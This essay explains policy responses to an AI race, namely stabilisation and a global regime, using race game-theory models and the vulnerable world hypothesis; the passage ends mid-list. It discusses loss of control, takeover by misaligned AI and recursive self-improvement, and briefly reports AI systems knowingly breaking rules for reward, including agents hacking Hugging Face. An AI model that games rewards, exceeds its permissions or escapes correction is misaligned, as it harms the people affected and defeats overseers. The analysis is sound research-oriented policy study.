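# Stabilisation and a global regime as responses to a dangerous race toward advanced AI

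## The race and the two responses

Stabilisation and a global regime are two political responses to the danger that competition will make artificial intelligence (AI) less safe. A handful of companies, backed by governments, are in a race to build machines that outperform people at almost every kind of mental work. Each expects to gain a great deal by getting there first, so each has a reason to trade safety for speed.

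Stabilisation means measures strong enough to stop anyone, anywhere, from developing or using a dangerous technology, either by putting it under central control or by monitoring it closely enough to intercept a forbidden move in time. The stabilisation option is the ability to do this at short notice, and those who have it might never use it.

A global regime is a set of agreed principles, rules and procedures that states use to decide together about AI this powerful. Its purpose is for the world to make these decisions deliberately, with the people they affect taking part.

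Both ideas go back to Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), an attempt to identify what the governance of such AI should achieve, regardless of one's politics.

### The technology and the harms people fear

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, from writing software to planning a research programme. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Bostrom and colleagues imagine machines cheap enough to replace nearly all human labour, including scientific research. Early versions might then quickly build better ones, a feedback loop usually called an "intelligence explosion".

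Today's leading systems are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of adjustable values called weights. Developers set these weights through training rather than by hand. A computer runs the network on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired result, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. In a 2017 talk, the political scientist Allan Dafoe gave the example of a Google DeepMind system that received only the pixels of an Atari screen and the score, and after about a day of play beat people at a range of games.

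Training produces a model's weights, which are stored in computer files. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for download, which makes the models "open-weight", while the leading American companies have mostly kept theirs secret.

Training AI takes compute, which means chips, the data centres that house them, and electricity. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 of them a second would complete about 8.6 × 10^21 in a hundred days of uninterrupted work, and ten thousand such chips would complete about 8.6 × 10^25. One chip alone would need some 2,700 years for the same run. Training at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI of the day, therefore takes many thousands of advanced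 chips, as Barnett and Scher note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The compute needed for a given level of ability varies, though, and some Chinese developers have trained strong models with far less than their American rivals used.

Language models go through two stages of training. In pre-training they learn to predict text, most of it from the internet. In post-training developers refine the model, often by rewarding success on tasks that a program can check, such as coding and mathematics. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic combined divide their compute. Post-training took about 5% in early 2024 and is projected to take 55% by late 2026, while the share of pre-training is projected to fall from 67% to 7%.

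One feared harm is loss of human control, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. Dafoe, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, traced the worry to engineers giving a very powerful optimiser a slightly wrong objective, which it then achieves. The worry does not depend on machines being conscious. People who take the risk seriously differ widely on its size. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome if superintelligence comes soon, and human extinction as its likely result. The AI researchers surveyed by Dafoe and his colleagues gave a median 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, including extinction, but that survey predates every current system.

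The other feared harm is that people will use AI destructively. Barnett and Scher give biological weapons as an example. Bostrom and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which superintelligence helps someone discover a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build once invented. Completely solving the control problem would not remove this danger, since an obedient system would still follow a user who wants to cause harm. Barnett and Scher also worry about war between great powers over AI and about a lasting global dictatorship.

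### Who is racing, and how fast

In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the main competitors at the American frontier, according to Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). Others, including xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, also build models. The lead among the top three is small and changes hands often. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In November, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

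In China, by contrast, Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

These developers trail the Americans, but the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47. Part of that gap comes from a recent change in the index's tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not follow American work closely. They follow it by training on the outputs of American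 models (distillation), copying methods that others have already proven, and sometimes theft.

The American and Chinese governments are both involved in the race, most visibly through their policies on chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and late in 2026 it tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimated that such remote access had supplied nearly a quarter of China's AI compute, and smuggled chips another fifth (Hindustan Times, *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*). China has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, which the United States had approved for sale, so that Chinese companies turn to domestic suppliers.

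These parties may not all be racing towards the same goal. Gul describes American companies as aiming for general intelligence and Chinese companies as more concerned with practical uses and with spreading the technology through the economy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's policy. The fear of losing can still drive a race. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She thinks the anxiety comes more from a general sense of Chinese strength than from any measured gap at the frontier.

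The speed of AI progress is also in dispute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is known for a chart of models' "time horizon", the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In the first version of the chart, from March 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and among more recent models it has doubled about every four. In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities still grew exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that required judgement. For example, METR asked the models to design new evaluations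 of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

A second METR investigation that month drew more alarm because it concerned AI that speeds up the building of AI. METR had unusual access to Anthropic and concluded that capabilities there were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research on AI. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes these findings and reads them as a sign that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, may be less than a year away. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions because the public version leaves out some of the evidence that most influenced them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small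 pilot experiment that points the same way. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 to speed up a piece of software took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. The pilot covered a single task and compared only two models, so it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

Evidence from ordinary work is much less dramatic. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete in practice are far shorter than forecasts based on METR's chart imply, and that the gap is growing. This evidence is easier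 to reconcile with benchmark results than it seems, because programs can usually check success on a benchmark but often can't check success in an office. It is unsettled how far progress on benchmarks carries over to office work, and much of the disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive depends on this.

### Where the two responses come from

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the first version of *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* in 2016 for states, technology firms, investors and campaigning organisations. A desideratum is a quality one should want something to have, in this case the governance of superintelligence. The three revised the paper over several years, and it appeared in 2020 in an Oxford University Press volume on the ethics of AI. They assumed, without arguing for it, that superintelligence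 was likely this century and considered what would follow.

People disagree about the ends of politics, so the "vector field" method is designed to find changes of direction that would make sense from many starting points. Let X be the weight a person thinks states should give some objective today, and let Y be the special circumstances superintelligence would bring. The task is to find a function f such that, by her own values, she should give the objective the weight f_Y(X) once Y holds. In the simplest case, f_Y(X) = X + c, where c is a constant, and everyone moves by the same amount. The method gets its name because the shifts, drawn for every political position at once, form a field of arrows.

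For example, a poor state that gives 0.1% of its national income in foreign aid changes little. But if a state is so rich that 0.1% would buy everyone in the world an excellent life, going from nothing to 0.1% matters enormously, and going from 0.1% to 10% may matter much less. People who disagree about how generous states should be can then still agree that such a state must give something.

The method depends on finding such patterns. If superintelligence called for a different shift from every ideology, f would be only a lookup table, as the paper acknowledges. The method also excludes advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. If the new circumstances gave two rivals stronger reasons to attack each other, "attack more" would still not count as a desideratum. The remaining desiderata fall under four headings: efficiency, allocation, population and process. The arrows show only direction,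 not how much of one desideratum to give up for another when the two conflict.

Both responses stem from what Bostrom and colleagues call catastrophic global coordination failure, in which parties who cannot coordinate bring about a disaster they would all rather avoid. One of their examples is a race to superintelligence, and other researchers have since built formal models of such races. To prepare for these failures, Bostrom and colleagues suggest improving existing international institutions, strengthening norms of cooperation, and studying global governance up to and including world government. They also suggest that it may be wise to prefer paths of development that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, for use if the world needed stabilising. Their discussion leads to a desideratum they call conditional stabilisation,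 under which drastic measures would arrive in time if nothing less would avert catastrophe.

The 2020 text covers the elements of a global regime mostly under the heading of process, though none of its desiderata has that name. It calls for wisdom and technical understanding in whoever governs the transition, rules that can adapt, and the capacity either to decide quickly or to slow events down until decisions can catch up. Dafoe had been more concrete in his 2017 talk. He said that whatever body oversees the development of AI should have a constitution, enough transparency for citizens to see that it keeps to that constitution, and a peaceful way of replacing its leaders. He also thought at the time that stopping AI was politically infeasible. Eight years later, Barnett and Scher centred their agenda on the ability to stop, which they called the "Off Switch", and hoped that governments would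 use it to enforce a halt to frontier development.

Bostrom and colleagues leave open who would hold these powers. Stabilisation might require a feasible option "for some actor or actors", and "some agency", which could be one person or many, centralised or dispersed, should control the transition as a whole. A single government or an assembly of all states could fit either description. Both responses therefore raise the question of who may stop the development of AI and who decides what happens next.

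## What makes a race dangerous

A race to build advanced AI is dangerous if the winner gains a large benefit that the others cannot share, going faster means taking less care, an accident would hurt everyone, and no competitor can trust the rest to slow down. People dispute all four premises. Some who doubt that winning would be worth much still think racing is a serious mistake.

### Whether winning would be decisive

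People usually see the prize as a decisive strategic advantage, which the winner would gain by turning faster research and economic growth into military strength. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for this. The new military power would have to arrive very quickly, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual improvement. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, which holds as long as a country would have enough weapons left after a surprise attack to strike back. Superintelligence might do this by locating an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or by designing a missile defence that stops every missile.

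The political scientist James Fearon is sceptical in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, written with Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) summarises him as arguing that states could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question more generally whether a small lead in AI would be enough for dominance. If AI capability is ranked in numbered levels, dominance may require a gap as wide as level 30 against level 15. People who want their country to race seem to assume instead that at some level AI will dominate anything weaker, even AI from one level below.

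A gap that wide would be hard to open and keep. Rivals can catch up through distillation or theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level cybersecurity scale, on which the highest level means protection against the best-resourced states, and put AI companies at level two or three. A country that thought it was losing could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Military strength also depends partly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which better software alone does not produce.

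An obvious reply is that an intelligence explosion could open a wide gap before anyone reacted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a decisive advantage requires someone to stay in control of the AI, which an explosion makes less likely. This risk of losing control is a good reason not to want a decisive advantage, but it does not show that the gap would stay small. METR's findings at Anthropic make the reply harder to dismiss than it was in 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not call any of their points conclusive.

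However, governments could race for a prize that doesn't exist if they believe it does. Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis even if no such strike were possible.

### What speed costs

If racing doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it, so they get less done at every level of capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing takes away developers' ability to hold back, on which much safety research depends. They use a framework from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which a developer has a capability frontier (how powerful its AI is) and a safety range (how powerful an AI it could handle safely). Many safety researchers work on tests that would show when the frontier is about to leave the range, but such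 a warning is of little use to a developer who can't stop.

A serious argument for speed is that safety researchers need frontier models to study, because results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones. Future models might also do much of the safety research themselves. Slowing down would then slow safety work too, and delay cures for diseases and other benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that frontier models help safety research. But of the five kinds of catastrophe they list, only a takeover by AI with the wrong goals has a mainly technical remedy. The others are deliberate misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Preventing these takes laws, treaties and institutions, and faster AI progress does not make legislatures work faster.

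The argument that competition erodes safety is stronger than the direct evidence for it. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence, then disbanded the team in 2024, reportedly without having kept the promise. This is consistent with the argument but doesn't show that rivalry was the reason.

### Who would be hurt

An AI that escaped human control would threaten its makers as much as their rivals. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who favours racing has to accept this, because if superintelligence could overpower the armed forces of a great power, it could also overpower a country that built it and lost control. A sudden leap in ability would make winning the race decisive, but it would also make control hardest, because methods that worked on earlier systems may fail and developers would have no time to find new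 ones.

They add two dangers that would remain even if control were perfect. The first is war, because rivals who can spy on a superintelligence project will keep pace with it, and rivals who can't have a reason to attack before it succeeds. The second is tyranny at home, since the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Winning the race could therefore end the liberal democracy that a country had raced to save.

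Rendall and colleagues are less sure about war. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, though they think this could change if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. On loss of control, they quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI greatly threatens human survival or that it poses no threat. They also cite newer evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to gain reward, including METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

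A shared danger restrains a state only if the state considers that danger sufficiently worse than defeat. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or use it to dominate the United States. If the government regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%.

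### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

The popular argument for racing is "If we don't build it, they will." *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, explains that this argument describes a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes that the description fits. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each side's best choice whatever the rival does, yet both would be better off if both held back. In a trust dilemma, by contrast, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

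The dilemmas differ in their payoffs. The numbers below are illustrative, and only their order within each row matters for telling the dilemmas apart.

| Payoff to a state | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The same after their objections | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
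| Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, a side does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). An outcome is stable if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. With these numbers, the only stable outcome is that both race. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a side does better by holding back if its rival does the same (10 instead of 2), so mutual restraint is also stable.

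Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone, because winning may not be decisive, and the payoff for a mutual race, because of its risks. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but with their numbers it is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. Their case also requires racing alone to be worse than mutual restraint, which Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are meant to establish.

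In a trust dilemma, whether a state should hold back depends on p, the chance that its rival will. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better once p exceeds one in nine. This is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. The conclusion depends heavily on the 10, which is the value of mutual restraint. If that value were 3, a state would have to think its rival more likely than not to hold back.

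*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that simultaneously choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. When the gain from being first exceeds the perceived risk of accelerating, both tend to accelerate. When the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Which dilemma states face therefore depends largely on how dangerous they believe the technology is.

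The danger of a race also depends on what the rivals believe about each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied in 2025 that a true race had begun, and Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, a government that races because it thinks its rival is certain to do so may provoke that rival into racing.

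### Knowing too much about a rival

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of a race to the bottom in AI safety, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

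A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the first team's payoff is 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing to another team is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill counts for more than willingness to take risks.

Suppose first that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to the team, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case lowering its safety adds ε to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/en. If μ/en is 1 or more, the team chooses complete safety.

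If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins and its safety depends on its lead, Δ. It can afford a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, before the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. A leader with a close rival therefore takes very few. For two teams and μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
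|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Which of the two kinds of knowledge is safer can vary. At the lower enmity, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Adding more teams usually increases the risk, which rises from 50% to 80% with five fully hostile teams that know nothing.

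Armstrong and colleagues consider teams that learn how capable their rivals are and all keep racing, with no agreement to check. Their result is therefore not an argument against inspecting a rival's data centres under a treaty. Such an inspection would check whether the rival has stopped, which is different from learning that it is close behind, although an inspector might well learn both.

### When pausing is in a state's interest

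In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that limit and replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing. The paper is a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

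Four variables describe the situation of the two states. The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. C is the harm uncontrolled superintelligence would do to each state, measured against a safe win worth 1, so C = 5 means a catastrophe five times as bad as a safe win is good. The last variable, σ, measures how much luck decides which state wins. It is meant to represent uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, but in the formulas one state always wins. The more luck matters, the less a state gains by neglecting safety.

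In Roussel and colleagues' model, a racing state that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. They derive this figure from surveys, including one in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. These are opinions about advanced AI in general, and nobody has measured how much risk racing adds, so the 15% is best read as a round number for trying out the model.

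The results fall into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states prefer to pause. In Preemption, which is most likely when the two states are nearly level, a race is the only stable outcome. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in a trust dilemma. Subversion arises when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

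An invented example with the same structure shows where the boundaries come from. Suppose two equally capable states each choose whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while a winner that paused never does. A state that races beats one that pauses 90% of the time, and if both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win.

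| Choices | Average payoff to the state |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C) + 0.1 × 0 = 0.765 − 0.135C |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.85 × 0 − 0.15C) = 0.1 − 0.135C |
| Both race | 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.15C) + 0.5 × (0.85 × 0 − 0.15C) = 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better when 0.5 > 0.765 − 0.135C, or when C is above about 2. If the rival races, pausing is better when 0.1 − 0.135C > 0.425 − 0.15C, or when C is above about 22.

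Below 2, only racing is stable, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. From 2 to 22, both racing and pausing are stable, and the states are in a trust dilemma. Above 22, only pausing is stable. The upper threshold is so high because a state that pauses alone cuts the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5% and gives up most of its chance of winning. If both pause, the risk disappears.

These thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. With one of Roussel and colleagues' own settings, a racer beats a pauser about 82% of the time, and the thresholds for equal states are about 1.6 and 8.9. If a racer always beat a pauser, the upper threshold would vanish because pausing alone would not reduce the risk, and racing would be the best reply to a racer however terrible the catastrophe. The results therefore depend heavily on the assumption that a pausing state can still win, and can do so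 with no risk. "Pausing" in this model is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a complete halt. Roussel and colleagues also assume a single round of play and a race that ends with the first success, and they acknowledge that relaxing either assumption could change the results.

The trust dilemma in the middle of the example is the most useful part for policy. As C rises, a state quickly needs less confidence that its rival will pause: at least 67% at C = 3, about 38% at C = 5 and about 14% at C = 10. Verification can help a great deal here, because neither side wants to cheat if the other is honest. When C is below 2, verification alone is not enough. A state would race even if it knew for certain that its rival had paused, so an agreement would also need penalties or some power to stop a state that cheats.

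Both governments also have to take the danger seriously. A government that estimates C at 1 will race regardless, and a rival that estimates it at 10 but expects this will race too. Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of C are rising, but their model gives both states the same C, so it doesn't cover cases where they disagree.

Improving the loser's outcome also helps. If a safe loss is worth 0.5 instead of 0, a mutual pause is worth 0.75 and racing against a pauser is worth 0.815 − 0.135C, so the lower threshold falls to 0.065/0.135, or about 0.5. Pausing against a racer is worth 0.4825 − 0.135C and a mutual race is worth 0.6375 − 0.15C, so the upper threshold is 0.155/0.015, or about 10. A believable promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma without changing anyone's mind about the danger. The example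 understates what the winner would give up under such a promise, because the winner still receives the full 1.

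## What stabilisation means and why it may have to be prepared early

Conditional stabilisation, as Bostrom and colleagues describe it, means that if a catastrophic failure of global coordination would happen without drastic measures, someone takes those measures in time to prevent it. This requirement is met without any action if no such failure ever threatens, but measures taken a week too late would not meet it.

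The stabilisation option is a means to this end. Meeting the requirement might take a feasible way to establish a singleton (a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level), to run intensive global surveillance, or to suppress the spread of dangerous technology or knowledge. Having the option does not guarantee that anyone will use it well. Its holders could miss the danger, argue about it for too long, or act when there was no need. Acting needlessly would not breach the requirement, because it is worded as an if-then condition. But a needless or endless halt would conflict with another desideratum on the same list, "expeditious progress", which means that people should get the benefits of AI quickly and that safe superintelligence should eventually arrive.

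### What sets stabilisation apart

Stabilisation is a separate aim from ordinary political stability, which Bostrom and colleagues call "non-turbulence" and which means that political systems keep order, adapt to change and soften its effects on society. A country could be orderly while its AI companies raced towards disaster, and stopping them might cause a lot of turmoil.

States could use the stabilisation option to halt dangerous development, put it under central control, or let it continue under close watch. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) argues that strong enough policing and global governance would make it safe to carry on with science and technology. Bostrom thinks that ending all technological progress would itself be an existential catastrophe, though he favours holding back particular lines of work, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium.

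Stabilisation has to cover everyone who could cause the catastrophe, whereas arms control can be worth having even if some states stay outside it or keep part of their arsenals. Decades of effort to control nuclear weapons produced only limited disarmament, and nine states had them when Bostrom wrote.

A singleton, by contrast, has much more power than stabilisation requires. By definition, it can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. Bostrom's argument supports only the ability to resolve disputes that would devastate civilisation if left unresolved, so states could go on disagreeing about everything else.

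### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as pulling balls out of a large urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

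This condition, which is roughly the world as it is, has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it almost impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
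- People and states have very varied motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A 15% death toll is more than twice the share of the population killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because preventing a disaster on this scale might already outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

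The world is stabilised against a vulnerability once it has left the semi-anarchic condition in a way that prevents that vulnerability from causing a catastrophe. The changes needed therefore depend on the type of vulnerability, and Bostrom distinguishes four types.

| Type | Thought experiment | Who causes the disaster | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few people willing to destroy at any cost | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some states refuse to police |
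| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states with a strong reason to act | Global governance |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many people, each doing slight damage | Global governance, so that every state regulates |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Well-meaning people who overlook a hidden risk | More caution, provided nobody less careful follows |

In the "easy nukes" thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in the 1930s that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. He cannot keep the secret for long, because he has to explain the danger to persuade colleagues not to publish, and others will find the method anyway. Governments cannot remove the ingredients, which are everywhere. The threat of punishment stops most people, but not the "apocalyptic residual", the few who would use the method regardless. If only one person in a million belonged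 to this group, it would have about 8,000 members today, each able to destroy a city.

The remedy is preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to catch a plotter before he finishes. Bostrom illustrates it with the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted video and audio to AI systems. If the software detects suspicious activity, a "freedom officer" looks at the feed and can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

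All this would do little about a "safe first strike". Suppose two nuclear superpowers could easily track each other's submarines but hardly detect a missile launch, so that neither could count on striking back. Whichever side struck first would be relatively unharmed and the other would be destroyed, so fear alone could start a war. Seeing everything its own citizens do would not make a state safer from the other, and might make it more dangerous, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments with strong control over their populations. The remedy is global governance that can ban the weapons and inspect for them, or keep its own arsenal against any state that tries to rebuild.

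Some dangers need both remedies. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country without adequate policing would put everyone at risk. Bostrom says that it would be unacceptable for a country to refuse such policing, even if its constitution protected privacy. By contrast, global warming several times worse than it is would need global governance but no Panopticon, because emissions build up slowly, governments can penalise polluters afterwards, and it matters little if a few polluters go unpunished.

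### Which type of danger advanced AI would be

Bostrom groups a race to superintelligence with safe first strike, because rivalry can push a leading developer to launch its AI before it is safe. One of his nuclear examples has the same structure. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead shown a 1% chance of ignition, and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. Nobody in this example wants a catastrophe, and an enforceable agreement between the rivals would remove the reason to risk one.

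Agreement would not remove every danger from AI. States that trusted each other completely could still build a superintelligence they wrongly believed to be safe. That hidden risk would resemble the strangelet scenario, in which a physics experiment unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. The gradual handover of power to machines that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe is closer to the "worse global warming" scenario, since each company or ministry might gain a little by automating one more decision.

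The risks of loss of control and deliberate misuse depend heavily on how many chips it takes to build a dangerous system. If it takes ten thousand advanced chips today and the number halves every year, a rate invented for illustration, it would take 78 chips after seven years and only one or two after thirteen. At ten thousand chips, a handful of governments could agree on controls among themselves. At 78, a small company or a criminal gang could undermine those controls by building a system of its own. At one or two, the situation would be something like "easy nukes", and preventing people from building such systems would require surveillance of individuals.

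The type would change well before anyone could do it alone. Bostrom compares two cases in which teams of five semi-skilled people each work for a year. If each team can make one bulky, low-yield nuclear device, most cities probably survive even when many such teams are at work. If a team can make a germ that kills billions from a single release, civilisation probably falls within a few years. The more damage one success does, the harder it can be to achieve and still threaten civilisation. An AI that nobody could control and that could overpower states would be in the same category as the germ.

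The cost of obtaining dangerous AI could also fall suddenly if someone stole or published a dangerous model's weights. Stabilising AI while it is still expensive to build and its weights are secret would therefore intrude much less on people's lives than doing so later. Bostrom argues more generally that restricting materials works well against some threats but fails when the ingredients are already widely available.

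### Why waiting may not work

It would be simpler to wait until the danger is plain and then act. Bostrom doubts that this would work, for reasons that fit together as follows:

1. Agreeing on strong measures and building the means to carry them out takes years.
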